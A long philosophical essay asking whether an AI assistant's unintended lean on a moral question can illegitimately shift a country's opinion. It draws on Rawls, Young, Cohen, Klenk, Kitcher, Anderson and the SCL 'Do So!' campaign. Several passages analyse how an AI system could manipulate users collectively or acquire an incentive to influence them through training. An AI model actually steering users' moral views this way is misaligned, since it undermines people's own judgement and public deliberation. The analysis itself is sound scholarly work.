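Rawls's argument is about people whose own agreements become unfair. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), by the political theorist Iris Marion Young, describes how the ordinary behaviour of many people can leave someone with almost nothing to agree to. Young's example is Sandy, a single mother of two who works in a suburban mall and has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building and plans to convert it. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but flats near her work are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She has to spend her savings on a car so that she can live further out, and after two months she finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from her job. The landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there typically do. She no longer has the money, so she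 faces homelessness.

The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) retells Sandy's story and points out that everyone who dealt with her obeyed the law and treated her decently. Young still calls the outcome a structural injustice, which in the 2003 lecture means a harm that comes to people through structural processes in which many others take part. She doesn't regard it as bad luck, because a housing market of that kind will predictably leave some people in Sandy's position.

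Young later defined structural injustice more fully, in a passage the philosopher Jonathan Wolff quotes in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). On this definition, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities. The same processes enable other people to dominate, or give them a wide range of opportunities to develop and use theirs. Young also proposed a model of who is responsible for changing such processes.

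Frail parents in the invented country could end up much like Sandy. If their children no longer feel obliged to take them in, and voters have not yet funded an alternative, a widower with few savings may have nowhere to go. That might well be unjust. But his complaint is that he has no home, and he would have it even if the country had reached its new view through years of excellent public debate. Sandy's case shows that a fair history can have an unjust outcome. To call the influence itself illegitimate, a critic has to find something wrong with how people's views changed.

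Young's later definition helps with this if the capacity at risk is the capacity to judge. Mass reliance on one adviser could then meet both halves of the definition, by depriving people of the means to form their own moral views and by giving the adviser's developer unusual power over what they think. Wolff adds that on Young's account a threat of harm is enough. So people could suffer a structural injustice even if their only adviser treats every question fairly, because they would have no defence if it stopped doing so.

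Wolff argues that a structural harm need not be an injustice. When millions of shoppers start buying online, shopkeepers lose trade, but it is debatable whether anyone has treated them unjustly. A priest whose parishioners now take their questions to the assistant is in a similar position. He had no right to their attention, so he has no complaint about losing it. If anyone has a complaint, the parishioners do, because they have lost a source of disagreement.

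No single landlord or buyer shapes the whole housing market in Sandy's city, but one developer may have caused the assistant's lean in the invented country. Young distinguished structural injustice from harm attributable to the specific policies of a state or another powerful institution. If the developer chose the lean or knowingly kept it, the shift may be harm of the second kind, and calling it structural would understate the developer's responsibility.

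### Whether arguments work like trades

Opinions are not scarce the way property is. Fans who pay Wilt Chamberlain to play have less money afterward, but a woman who persuades her brother still has her opinion. Wealth can build up in a few hands because money that one person holds is money that others lack. Opinions don't concentrate this way when many people come to share them, so Rawls's argument that fair transactions can lead to a dangerous concentration doesn't apply to persuasion as it stands.

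Attention is limited, however. If the woman spends an evening with the assistant, she can't spend it arguing with her brother, and a newspaper will drop its column on family life if too few people read it. The parallel therefore has to be between a concentration of wealth and a concentration of listeners. The second is easier to reverse, since nobody owns the listeners and the woman can call her brother tomorrow. It becomes harder if he has also stopped thinking about the question, or if he asks the same assistant and reads her the answer.

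A deeper objection to the parallel is that a fair trade can leave someone with less to bargain with next time, whereas a good argument seems to leave the listener better prepared for the next discussion. She has gained a reason, and it is just as good if a million other people have heard it too. If honest persuasion strengthens the abilities it depends on, it may not need separate rules to protect them, and Nozick's comparison with logic would fit arguments better than it fits property.

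But the comparison works best for strict deduction, where a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after someone adds more. Moral advice rarely works this way. The woman might decide against taking her father in after hearing, truthfully, that she might lose her job, then change her mind back after hearing that he gave up his own job to raise her. Because her view depends on which truths she has heard so far, a series of true statements can leave her with a view that a fuller account would overturn. Other sources are valuable partly because they tend to mention what the first one left out.

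Small weaknesses can also add up across steps, which cannot happen in a valid deduction. If each of a hundred steps in an argument has a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all hundred are sound is only about 37%. If legitimacy comes in degrees, a long series of almost legitimate steps might similarly lead to a clearly illegitimate result, although legitimacy is not a probability. Some tests for conversations do allow for degrees, including Sunstein's 2016 definition of manipulation.

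This is a problem for the preservation principle when one person has many conversations over the years and each leaves her slightly less able to judge the next. It is less clearly a problem when a million people have one slightly flawed conversation each. A defender of the acts-only view can say that a million trivial complaints, held by a million different people, are still trivial. To answer that, a critic would have to show that somebody can complain about the total, which can't be done with an analogy to chains of reasoning.

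### Choices inside the structure

Rawls's argument leads him to a division of labour in which institutions maintain fair background conditions, and people may pursue their own aims within them without keeping track of the overall result. A developer might find this convenient, because schools, newspapers and regulators could look after the nation's capacity for judgement while the assistant answered questions in any honest way.

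In *Where the Action Is*, Cohen argues that justice applies to more than institutions. Rawls applies his principles of justice to the basic structure of society because it affects people's lives so profoundly. Cohen replies that limiting this structure to laws backed by force would be arbitrary, because the customs of family life affect people just as deeply. But including customs also brings in everyday choices, because a custom exists only as long as people keep acting on it. The law may treat husbands and wives identically while everyone expects a wife with a full-time job to do most of the housework. In the invented country, people might say that "children" owe their parents care and take for granted that this means daughters.

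That example also complicates the idea of protecting the country's old moral conversation from the assistant. If families and priests had always overlooked what daughters gave up, an assistant that mentions a daughter's career may be correcting a long-standing unfairness. Independent voices are worth having, but these may all have shared the same bias.

The habit of asking the assistant first is a custom in Cohen's sense. No law requires it, but each person who adopts it makes it a little more natural for the next and leaves slightly fewer people to ask instead. On Cohen's view, anyone who judges how a country gets its moral advice must also judge the choices behind that pattern, including how the assistant tends to answer. It could suggest that the woman talk to her brother or invite her to keep asking. Both answers may be honest, and both might pass a test applied to single interactions,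 but over millions of conversations they would affect the background in opposite ways.

Critics can say all this without blaming the users. Cohen holds that a pattern of choices can be unjust even if the people who make them deserve little blame, since going against custom is often very hard. A carer who asks the assistant at midnight because nobody else is awake has done nothing wrong. Those who hold that only single acts can be illegitimate are therefore mistaken if they take every criticism of the combined result as an insult to the people who changed their minds.

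Cohen claims to have shown only that everyday choices are not exempt from justice, and says that showing a particular choice to be unjust takes a further argument. He also believes that customs can achieve some of what laws do. In 1988, top executives earned 6.5 times as much as production workers in West Germany and 17.5 times as much in the United States. He attributes the difference partly to a more egalitarian ethos in West Germany. A custom of taking hard moral questions to more than one adviser might similarly protect people's independence without regulation.

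Some libertarians reach a related conclusion. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Later Rawls's Critique of Libertarianism* (2012) largely accepts Rawls's criticism of Nozick but denies that only a state can provide the public rules a society needs. Courts, priests, social norms and friends can all help settle moral disagreements. It also argues that even people who are better at interpreting morality have no natural authority over everyone else. Likewise, if an assistant turns out to reason about ethics better than most of its users, that would be a good reason to consult it, but not a reason for people to give up judging for themselves.

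### What the parallel can support

Nozick's principle remains plausible as a conditional claim. If the starting point and every step were legitimate, it is hard to see how the result could be illegitimate. But the acts-only defender tries to show that the steps were legitimate by examining conversations one at a time, and Rawls's argument, adapted to persuasion, gives good reason to think this can fail. A listener's ability to weigh what she hears depends partly on who else she could ask, and that may change while the conversations stay the same.

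The argument from background conditions doesn't determine whose sources matter. Sinclair makes a similar point about global justice, where philosophers disagree over whether duties to share wealth stop at national borders. The argument can't settle that dispute, because the rules it supports apply only as widely as people already assumed justice does. Sinclair doesn't blame Rawls for this, since Rawls never used the argument for that purpose. For moral persuasion, the relevant society might be the invented country, everyone who speaks its language, or a remote valley where all the families use one assistant. The choice matters because a country with ten rival advisers could still contain many people who have only one.

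The argument also depends little on the assistant's lean. An assistant with no lean could leave people just as dependent if everyone relied on it alone. And if the invented country still has lively churches, newspapers and family arguments, and its people are used to judging for themselves, then under Rawls's reasoning they have no complaint about the new majority, even though opinion would have stayed near an even split without the lean. A critic who thinks the lean itself wronged the country needs a different argument.

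## Manipulating a population without manipulating its members

A critic might argue that the assistant manipulated the country even though it manipulated none of the people who used it. Philosophers have described ways this could happen, although it sounds contradictory because a country consists of its people. They were writing about political advertising and social media, where somebody usually wants to change what people do. Nobody wanted the assistant's lean to change anything, so it matters whether an account of manipulation requires the influence to be intended.

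### Many small pushes

Benn and Lazar first consider individuals, and call an influence manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose options that advance her goals. It might exploit her emotions or mental shortcuts. They argue that it need not be hidden, because many of these weaknesses affect even people who know about them. Manipulation wrongs its target by damaging her autonomy and by treating her as a subordinate.

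Benn and Lazar think manipulation is more serious the more often it works and the worse the choice it leads to. By that measure, most targeted influence online does little to any one person. An advertisement rarely changes a given person's behaviour, and seeing it again doesn't add a fresh, independent chance that it will. People are also harder to sway when a decision matters a lot to them. Votes are an unusual case, because changing a person's vote hardly harms that person when one vote hardly ever decides an election. Benn and Lazar make an exception for people whose whole view of the world has changed because of what platforms showed them, and say these people have suffered serious manipulation.

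The effects on a group can be much larger. Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that is unlikely to change any given person but can change how a group behaves. They add that it exploits weaknesses in how groups decide, especially people's failure to coordinate. For example, a shopper may do well to buy the product with an Amazon Prime badge, but millions of such purchases help to put Amazon's competitors out of business. No shopper can prevent this by going elsewhere. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

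1. Targeted influence rarely changes what a given person does, and when it does, she usually has little at stake.
2. Each person therefore has at most a weak complaint about it.
3. Across millions of people, the same influence can still decide an election or a policy, since a shift of a fraction of a percentage point is sometimes enough.
4. Nobody has a claim of her own to one cumulative outcome over another, so the complaint can't simply be that things turned out this way.
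5. The wrong lies mainly in the unaccountable power that a few people gain over a population, and in the damage to people's ability to deliberate together.

Some people do change their minds, however, and it isn't obvious why long odds should weaken their complaint. Suppose a campaigner successfully manipulates Ann with a method that was almost certain to work. He also tries a method with a small chance of success on 25 other people, and it works only on Carl. If the odds made no difference, he would have wronged Carl as seriously as Ann. Benn and Lazar also assume that a failed attempt is almost as wrong as a successful one with the same odds, so he would have wronged each of the other 24 people almost as seriously as Ann, which is hard to believe. They conclude that a low chance of success makes manipulation less wrong even when it succeeds. Carl's autonomy suffers as much as it would have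 from a surer method, but the campaigner showed him less disrespect.

A critic could instead reject the assumption about failed attempts. If manipulation is wrong largely because it damages autonomy, a failed attempt lacks much of what makes manipulation wrong. The 24 would then have weak complaints, while Carl could still have a strong one. The odds are also different for someone who tries to influence millions. If each of six million conversations had an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing a mind, there would be a 99.8% chance of changing at least one. A company holding those conversations could truthfully tell each user that it was unlikely to change her mind, even though it would almost certainly change someone's.

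The argument about odds doesn't quite fit the woman who asked about her father, because it concerns a small chance of changing someone's mind completely, and the assistant made her slightly less sure. A slight shift in everyone's confidence can produce the same majority as a small chance of converting each person, so a survey of yes-or-no answers might not show which had happened. Her complaint is weak in either case, and perhaps weaker than a complaint about an advertisement, because the assistant gave her arguments to consider.

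### Power over the total

The earlier estimates suggest that a slight lean would move opinion by only one or a few percentage points, which would make little difference on a question where 80% of people already agree. But an assistant answers questions about many contested topics. If its answers lean slightly on a hundred such topics and move opinion by a point on each, they could determine the majority on those that are almost evenly split. Whoever can set the leans therefore has some power over those outcomes, without needing to know in advance which questions will be close.

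Benn and Lazar's complaint about power applies even if nobody meant to shift opinion. They worry less about which outcome a society ends up with than about how few people can influence so many. The developer has that power whether or not it uses it deliberately. It could retrain the assistant next month to favour the duty, and opinion might drift back without the public having any say. Users agreed to use the assistant, but Benn and Lazar argue that individual consent does little to make this kind of power legitimate.

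The philosopher Matthieu Queloz has raised a related worry about AI advisers that reason with their users and adapt to them. According to *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, a reply to him, he finds these features appealing in many ways but thinks they don't sufficiently protect people against interference by bad actors. Even if an adviser converses well with its users now, someone else could later take control of it.

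However, this complaint may not give the critic of the lean what she wants, because it is about the developer's position and not about the lean. The developer would have the same power if its assistant were perfectly balanced. One could also doubt that an unnoticed lean is an exercise of power at all. Benn and Lazar worry that a few people can influence populations to advance their own goals, but this lean advanced nobody's goals. They also object to influence tailored to each person's circumstances, whereas the invented assistant leans much the same way for everyone. The lean is still evidence that the developer's position has real consequences, even when nobody at the company is paying attention.

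Benn and Lazar also object that online influence undermines trust, because people tend to think it works on others but not on themselves. They compare this to suspecting that some of one's fellow citizens are Cylons, the robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that look human and that a central controller can reprogram. Even if there were very few, people would have less reason to argue with their neighbours in good faith. In the invented country, a priest who hears about the lean might decide that his neighbours are only repeating what they got from a machine. He might then stop trying to persuade them, and they would not hear his arguments.

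This kind of damage depends on what people believe about the influence, not on how strong it is. A journalist who exaggerates the assistant's power could therefore do more harm to public debate than the assistant itself. Benn and Lazar agree that people overestimate such influence, but they also blame companies that know how well it works and don't tell the public. In their example, something in the water might be turning people into Cylons, and the only private company that can test for it doesn't reliably publish the results. By the same reasoning, a developer that has measured its assistant's effect on opinion should publish the figures, even if they show hardly any effect.

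Benn and Lazar admit they have no easy remedy. Having platforms promote information because it is good for people would give the companies even more control over what people see. The same problem arises if citizens ask the developer to remove the lean, because the developer then has to decide for the whole country what a balanced answer about ageing parents would be. Giving that task to the government might be worse, since governments already have a lot of power over citizens.

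### The "Do So!" campaign

A campaign in Trinidad and Tobago is an example of deliberate influence over a group. The country's two main ethnic groups are people of African and of Indian descent, and neither has a majority. Afro-Trinidadians have tended to support the People's National Movement, which was in power in early 2010, and Indo-Trinidadians the United National Congress. Before the election that May, a pensioner named Percy Villafana crossed his arms to stop the prime minister from entering his property. Crossed arms and the words "Do So!" then appeared on posters and walls, as a sign that young people should refuse to take part in politics.

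A British firm called SCL was behind the campaign, though it appeared to come from young people themselves. Writers often attribute it to Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm later notorious for its use of Facebook data, but SCL launched that company only in 2013. Delić and Bassant, in *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed “Election Engineering” Campaign in Trinidad* (2022), report that Warner, a politician in the United National Congress, paid for the campaign. They cite a former SCL employee's statement to the FBI and an email from Warner's lawyer that mentions $62,000 for SCL and $15,000 for a "Do So" licence fee. In their version for the *Trinidad Guardian*, they note that Warner has consistently denied involvement to the local press.

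The best-known account of the strategy comes from a sales pitch that Alexander Nix, then head of Cambridge Analytica, gave to potential clients in 2016. A colleague recorded it, and openDemocracy's *‘They were planning on stealing the election’* (2019) published parts of the recording. Nix said the campaign had addressed all young people, African and Indian alike, to make them more apathetic. He expected young Indo-Trinidadians to vote anyway because their parents would tell them to, while young Afro-Trinidadians would stay at home. He claimed that turnout among people aged 18 to 35 had differed by about 40%, and that this had swung the election by about 6%.

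Nix was selling his company's services, and the election results give reason to doubt him. Overall turnout rose from 66.2% in 2007 to 69.9% in 2010. The opposition alliance won 60% of the vote, so a swing of 6% would not have changed which side got more votes. Its two main parties had together won a majority of votes in 2007, but they ran separately and took only 15 of 41 seats. The governing party's share did fall by about 6 percentage points in 2010, but it lost only about 13,000 votes, while the opposition gained about 91,000. Without the campaign, more of the governing party's supporters might have turned out. SCL also received a list of marginal constituencies to concentrate on, where a small effect could have mattered more. But none of this shows that the campaign decided the election.

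The people involved also disagree about its purpose. Sven Hughes, SCL's former head of elections, told Delić and Bassant that he had devised it without Nix and had wanted voters to feel able to stand up to the prime minister. He denied that it targeted anyone by race, but an SCL polling report obtained by the reporters describes the campaign as focusing specifically on Afro-Trinidadian voters. Nix told openDemocracy that the campaign was a protest against corruption and that SCL had never undertaken voter suppression.

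If Nix's description of the strategy is accurate, an interaction-level test would miss its most important part. Two friends, one of African and one of Indian descent, could have seen the same poster on the same wall, and neither would have found anything in it that singled him out. The poster was supposed to affect them differently because their families behaved differently. Similarly, an AI assistant could give everyone the same answer and still change opinion mainly in families where nobody else argues about the duty to parents.

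Nix also boasted of influencing a population with a true statement. He told clients that in Nigeria, his firm had spread the news that its own client's side was planning to steal an election. When observers later announced that the vote had not been free and fair, he said, people already knew and were less angry. He appears to have meant the 2007 election, though he has since denied that SCL worked in Nigeria that year. If the story is true, the firm gave people accurate information to make them less likely to resist together.

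### Emergent manipulation

In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro use "Do So!" to argue that someone can manipulate a group in a way that does not reduce to manipulating its members. They adapt Klenk's definition of manipulation as carelessness about reasons, replacing the individual with a group. In their version, a manipulator uses a tactic to try to get a group to do something, and disregards whether the tactic reveals any reasons the group may have for doing it.

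They call this manipulation "emergent" if it has three further features. It must be holistic, meaning it can't be reduced to the manipulation of individuals. It must also be achievable through many different combinations of people. Nix's plan, for example, needed enough young Afro-Trinidadians to stay at home, but it didn't matter which ones. Finally, it must involve powers or regularities that exist only at the group level, such as the group's capacity to mobilise. A large bloc of voters can change the result of an election by staying at home, but a single voter almost never can.

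Pham and colleagues describe two forms of emergent manipulation. They define the first, "stochastic manipulation", more narrowly than Benn and Lazar do. The manipulator contacts many people, expects to change only a few and needs only those few. This works better if people are already inclined to accept the message. In the second form, fragmented manipulation, the message reaches people through local sources they trust, and those sources may not know where it came from. The message seems to belong to a genuine movement, but a central group with a hidden agenda produced it.

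They think "Do So!" took both forms. So did the work of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American political groups on social media before the 2016 US presidential election. Its groups ranged from "Blacktivist" to "Stop All Immigrants". Its material reached about 126 million people on Facebook, and as Pham and colleagues point out, merely seeing it did not take away their ability to think for themselves.

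Pham and colleagues argue that the harm is a loss of trust and of what they call collective autonomy. In their example, every member of an assembly wants to build a public clinic and would contribute to it, but rumours about free-riders give each member reason to doubt the others, so the assembly votes the clinic down. Every member is rational and well informed, yet the assembly can't do what all its members want. They argue that this condition makes a government less legitimate in the usual political sense, because its decisions no longer reflect what citizens want together. Similarly, they say of "Do So!" that a young person who stayed at home might accept that choice as part of her own life story, but young voters as a group could not.

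The claim that none of this reduces to individuals is open to question. Klenk's original definition doesn't require anyone to lose autonomy. If SCL wanted young people to stay at home and didn't care whether its posters gave them a reason, it may have manipulated each person who saw a poster. Pham and colleagues can reply that the harm to the group would be the same whether or not particular members were manipulated. That is plausible, but it concerns why such campaigns matter and doesn't establish that a group can be manipulated when none of its members is.

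The assistant in the invented country seems to have the three features. A reader can't find the shift in any one conversation, it makes no difference which people changed their minds, and a new majority can change the law on home care, which no single citizen can do. The case also somewhat resembles the fragmented form, because if the woman's brother repeats the assistant's arguments at work, his colleagues will probably think they are his own.

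But Pham and colleagues' definition first requires an aim, and nobody aimed for the country to give up the duty. An unintended lean is therefore not emergent manipulation, however far it moves opinion. If the developer noticed the lean and kept it in order to change people's views, that would meet the first condition. Meeting the second would depend on whether the developer cared if the lean helped people see reasons for the change.

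One way to extend the definition is to replace the aim with something a machine can have. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates incentives from intent. Informally, an AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. *Rethinking Manipulation* makes a similar point about design. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers from leaving, so its influence is not accidental even if nobody intended it. With incentive or function in place of the aim, the definition could cover a feed that has learned to hold people's attention. It would probably still miss the lean, because training rewarded answers that raters liked, regardless of how those answers affected anyone's view of ageing parents.

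Pham and colleagues' idea of collective autonomy might be more useful here, since it doesn't obviously require a manipulator. We could ask whether the country's people, once they knew how the new majority arose, could accept its view as their own. But it is unclear who would answer for them. Most would probably say that the arguments were good and they were glad to have heard them. Young Afro-Trinidadians had a fairly clear common interest in voting, but the invented country has no such interest in one answer about what children owe. It may have an interest in reaching its answer in a way most people on both sides could accept, but Pham and colleagues do not say what that would involve.

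### Injustice without a manipulator

Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), starts instead with the person who is influenced. On this view, someone can be manipulated without anyone manipulating them. A belief or action is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello believes that his wife has betrayed him because Iago wronged him with lies. If he had picked up the same belief from a bad dream, it would be just as false, but nobody would call it manipulated. If Iago had been a machine with no intentions, Othello would be in the same position.

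An injustice in a belief's history does not always make the belief manipulated. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher David Enoch in which a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano, and she grows to love playing it. Klenk argues that her love of the piano is not manipulated, since it could have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice. He does not fully specify when an injustice is a relevant explanation, so some cases remain uncertain.

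An injustice also doesn't need a present-day wrongdoer. Klenk mentions the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on people who can't make sense of their own experiences because their society lacks the concepts, as when women had no term for sexual harassment. Technology can contribute to injustice in a similar way. If a city's underpasses are too low for some residents to reach a public beach they are entitled to visit, on Klenk's view the architecture manipulates them.

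An unintended lean could therefore produce manipulated beliefs if it involves an injustice, but the critic still has to say what the injustice is. Klenk suggests that people may be entitled to the truth, but the assistant told the truth. Users might also be entitled to balance from an adviser that presents itself as impartial, and Klenk allows that even a trivial injustice can count. But a lack of balance would be an injustice to each user, so it would not show that the population was manipulated while its members were not.

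The critic could instead say that the injustice is the developer's unaccountable power, but this power may not explain the shift in opinion. If the developer had answered to an elected board, but its assistant had kept the same unnoticed lean and the same users, opinion would have moved just as far. The lack of accountability helps explain the shift only if an accountable developer would have found and corrected the lean.

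It is also hard to say whose beliefs are manipulated. In the invented case, opinion would have stayed near an even split without the lean, so the lean explains the new majority. But many people would have changed their minds anyway, in both directions. Researchers might show that the lean added a million people to one side without being able to name any of them. Klenk's definition concerns particular beliefs and actions, so applying it to a majority as such goes further than he does.

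Klenk's view might also count against the country's old opinions. He discusses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's description of women in India who had come to regard abuse or unequal pay as normal. He says these women seem manipulated, because injustice explains what they came to accept. If a daughter in the invented country believes in the duty only because her family taught it to girls and excused boys, her belief may be manipulated too. Calling a majority manipulated in Klenk's sense can't settle whether the influence was unjust, because we would have to establish the injustice first.

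### Newspapers, churches and schoolbooks

A sceptic could say that this is ordinary mass persuasion under a new name. Newspapers have always taken sides, and churches have taught whole countries what children owe their parents. Most editorials and sermons leave most people unmoved but still shift overall opinion a little. The suspicion that a few people control public opinion is also old. openDemocracy quotes Edward Bernays, a founder of modern public relations, on the few who "pull the wires which control the public mind".

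Benn and Lazar give the sceptic some support. They conclude that targeted online advertising is generally not much more effective than other advertising, and that if tailoring messages to people's biases is manipulative, so is much of what advertisers have always done. Pham and colleagues' definition would also apply to a newspaper owner who wanted readers to stay at home on election day and didn't care whether the paper gave them a reason.

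The older persuaders differ from the assistant in ways that matter to the complaint about power, but not all of these differences count against the assistant.

| Persuader | Who can see what it tells people | How easily people can avoid it | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Anyone who reads a copy | Easily | Rival papers and letter writers |
| National church | Anyone who attends | Often with difficulty | Members of the congregation, usually afterwards |
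| Schoolbook | Pupils, teachers, parents and officials | Pupils usually can't | Teachers in class and parents at home |
| Assistant | Each user sees her own conversations, and the developer may see many | Fairly easily | Anyone the user chooses to consult |

Readers of a newspaper know that their neighbours have read the same page, and a rival editor can reply to it the next morning. The assistant's users talk to it separately. A priest who wanted to reply would not know what it had told his parishioners, or that it had told most of them much the same thing. People also expect an editorial or a sermon to take a side and can discount it accordingly, which is harder with an adviser that seems balanced.

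A national church is the hardest comparison for the critic to answer. It could teach one doctrine in every village, every week, to people who might suffer badly for staying away. The assistant has no such hold over its users, and it gives them arguments against the view it leans toward. If the assistant's influence is illegitimate because one institution shaped what a whole country thinks about parents, then the church's influence was at least as illegitimate. The church may also have helped produce the old even split in opinion.

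The critic can accept this. Many people did object to that kind of power in churches, press barons and governments that controlled schoolbooks. Many countries responded by protecting religious dissent or limiting how many news outlets one owner could hold. The sceptic is right that the complaint is old, but its age doesn't make it weak. These precedents do count against the word "manipulation", because anyone who applies it to a slight, unintended lean must also apply it to a great many sermons and editorials.

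The assistant is easier to check than any of them in one respect, because an outsider can send it the same question a thousand times and measure how its answers lean. Pourdavood and Jeripity Venkata did this on a smaller scale with real assistants. Nobody could have done it with a thousand priests, each of whom explained the duty to parents in his own words. But such an audit can't show how many people asked the question, what they had already heard from others, or whether the answer changed their minds.

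## Standards for how a society changes its moral views

Suppose researchers audit the assistant in the invented country and publish which way it leans. People would then know which way it had pushed them, but not whether they had changed their minds in a way they could defend. Those who judge only single acts of persuasion suspect that their critics merely dislike the result. To answer them, a standard for the whole process has to find fault with that process without first deciding what children owe their parents.

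The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023) that we beg the question if we judge a moral change by the values we already hold. But if the change came about through learning or discovery, that gives us some reason to believe it was an improvement.

A society's debate can also be better or worse than the exchanges that make it up. For this reason, Jane Mansbridge and other political theorists argued in 2012 that we should judge public discussion as a whole as well as its parts. A rally where nobody may speak for the other side is a poor discussion, but it may bring a neglected complaint to people who then discuss it well. Courteous reading groups can add up to a bad debate if everyone joins a group that already agrees with them. This argument allows for standards that apply to the whole process, but it doesn't supply one.

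### An inclusive conversation

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, proposed a detailed standard in his book *Moral Progress* (2021). He follows the American philosopher John Dewey in treating morality as something people keep adjusting to deal with their problems. Kitcher (2022) describes moral progress as "progress from rather than progress to", meaning that a society improves by overcoming its present troubles and not by approaching a fixed ideal. Kellogg's review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (2022) lists the book's eleven principles. The main ones work roughly as follows:

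1. Someone resents a situation that the accepted morality permits.
2. The complaint is urgent if well-informed representatives of the society's different perspectives, disposed to sympathise with the people complaining, would endorse it as urgent. It should then start an inquiry.
3. The inquiry should be an ideal conversation. It represents the perspectives of everyone with a stake, its proposals and arguments fit the best available information, and its participants engage with one another.
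4. A change is justified if an ideal conversation would endorse the move from the old situation to the new one.
5. The change is progress if it would survive an endless series of further justified changes.

A process can fail this standard if it leaves people out, if it relies on falsehoods, or if people talk without taking one another's needs seriously.

The last two steps concern what an ideal conversation would endorse, but a society might reach the same conclusion by terrible means. For example, a mob could force through a reform that everyone would have accepted after a fair hearing. Whether influence was legitimate depends on what actually happened, so the third step matters most for judging legitimacy because it measures the conversation a society really had.

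In the invented country, the assistant does fairly well on information, since what it tells people is true, but worse on engagement. The woman who asked about her father heard a machine describe his loneliness. He had no chance to tell her that she had misjudged what he wanted, and she didn't have to answer him. Six million such conversations could take place without a single parent and child discussing the matter. The verdict would improve if users generally went on to talk to their parents, or if pensioners' groups took part in a public debate that users followed. It would get worse if the assistant's answers replaced those talks.

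Where the change began also matters. If daughters had long resented doing most of the caring, and the assistant helped others see this, the country was dealing with a problem it already had. If nobody minded the duty and opinion drifted only because the assistant mentioned careers first, it is hard to name a problem the new view solved.

People may not complain about a rule they have learned to accept, a condition Kitcher calls false consciousness. His main example is women who agreed that certain ambitions were not for them. He therefore also wants societies to review such restrictions from time to time, even when nobody objects. On this view, an assistant does something useful when it asks a daughter whether her brothers could share the work, even if she has never thought of complaining.

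*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) argues that Kitcher has trouble justifying these reviews. The paper distinguishes a procedure that merely tends to produce progress from one whose results count as progress, whatever they are, because the procedure produced them. It reads Kitcher's procedure as the second kind. In that case, nothing outside the procedure can show that a restriction nobody minds is a problem. The paper also denies that a bad origin discredits a belief, since the belief might survive a better conversation. A daughter who learned the duty from threats of damnation might still accept it after hearing every side. This seems right, and it also applies to the new majority. Proof that a lean produced the majority's view would not show that a fair debate would have rejected that view.

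No society has ever held a conversation that met Kitcher's conditions. Kellogg points out that nobody invited the suffragists to converse, and quotes a commentator in Kitcher's book who sees much of moral progress as "a history of power". Kitcher treats such exclusions as correctable errors that made past progress needlessly slow. He reads history generously, believing that an approximation to the ideal conversation will emerge from it if we "focus only on the heroes".

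If every real change fails the standard, failing it can't by itself make the invented shift illegitimate. But the standard can still rank debates. One in which pensioners' groups were heard is better than one in which they weren't, even though neither is ideal. Kitcher also means his method for practical use. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he calls France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, where ordinary citizens discussed policy, a good start. The invented country could hold a similar convention on home care that brings together frail parents and exhausted carers.

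Kellogg thinks that accounts based on conversation and accounts based on power both leave out how conflict changes people's habits and the terms of a debate. His example is assisted dying in the United States. Jack Kevorkian, a doctor, helped patients die with a device that only the patient could activate, and went to prison for homicide in 1999. According to Kellogg, it took Kevorkian's sentence to move the debate beyond whether such deaths were suicide or homicide. Similarly, a court case about an abandoned widower might lead people in the invented country to ask who should pay when children can't provide care. An assistant that answers the original question six million times, however fairly, could make that shift less likely.

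### Challenge from below

Anderson, too, doubts that conversation is enough. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview, she describes moral inquiry as finding out which rules everyone can accept, and argues that those who benefit from a rule are poor judges of whether everyone can accept it. One of her examples is Condorcet, who devised the jury theorem. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately because existing laws violated their rights. He also thought slavery violated the rights of the enslaved, but proposed ending it so gradually that most people born into it in his day would have remained enslaved for decades. Anderson concludes that he was biased, since he would not have accepted such a delay for white women.

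American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that enslaved people kept escaping north, while free workers were not moving south in large numbers to ask for enslavement. Many others broke tools or left the plantation without a pass. These acts showed that enslaved people didn't accept the rules, which slaveholders could not have learned by debating with one another. Abolitionists also petitioned and boycotted sugar.

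Anderson uses "contention" to describe people complaining about a rule, demanding that it change and interfering with its ordinary operation. The interference matters because powerful people can ignore an argument. "Talk is cheap," she remarks of the segregationists who were happy to keep discussing civil rights forever. She compares methods for correcting moral bias with blind trials in medicine, which guard against wishful thinking. Conclusions reached with these methods are more reliable, though they may still be false.

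A process meets her standard only if the people burdened by a rule could challenge it and those who gained from it had to respond. It fails if critics keep quiet out of fear, or if they speak freely and everyone else carries on as before.

In the invented country, it isn't obvious who the powerful are. Under the old duty, parents and brothers may have had power over daughters. Once people drop the duty, frail parents depend on whatever their children and the voters choose to give them, and they are unlikely to protest and have little to withhold. If the change began with daughters who refused to do all the caring and made their families confront the problem, Anderson would have reason to see it as a correction of bias. If it began with a slant that developed because people of working age liked the answers, it looks more like a new bias in favour of those who gain.

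Anderson's other method, experiments in living, in which people try out different rules and see whether they can live with the results, could help with this. Some families in the invented country take a parent in and others don't, so researchers could find out how both groups fare. If residents of care homes kept trying to leave while parents in family homes wanted to stay, that would be evidence a little like the stream of people going north. The assistant's lean could affect how the public interprets such evidence, but not whether residents tried to leave.

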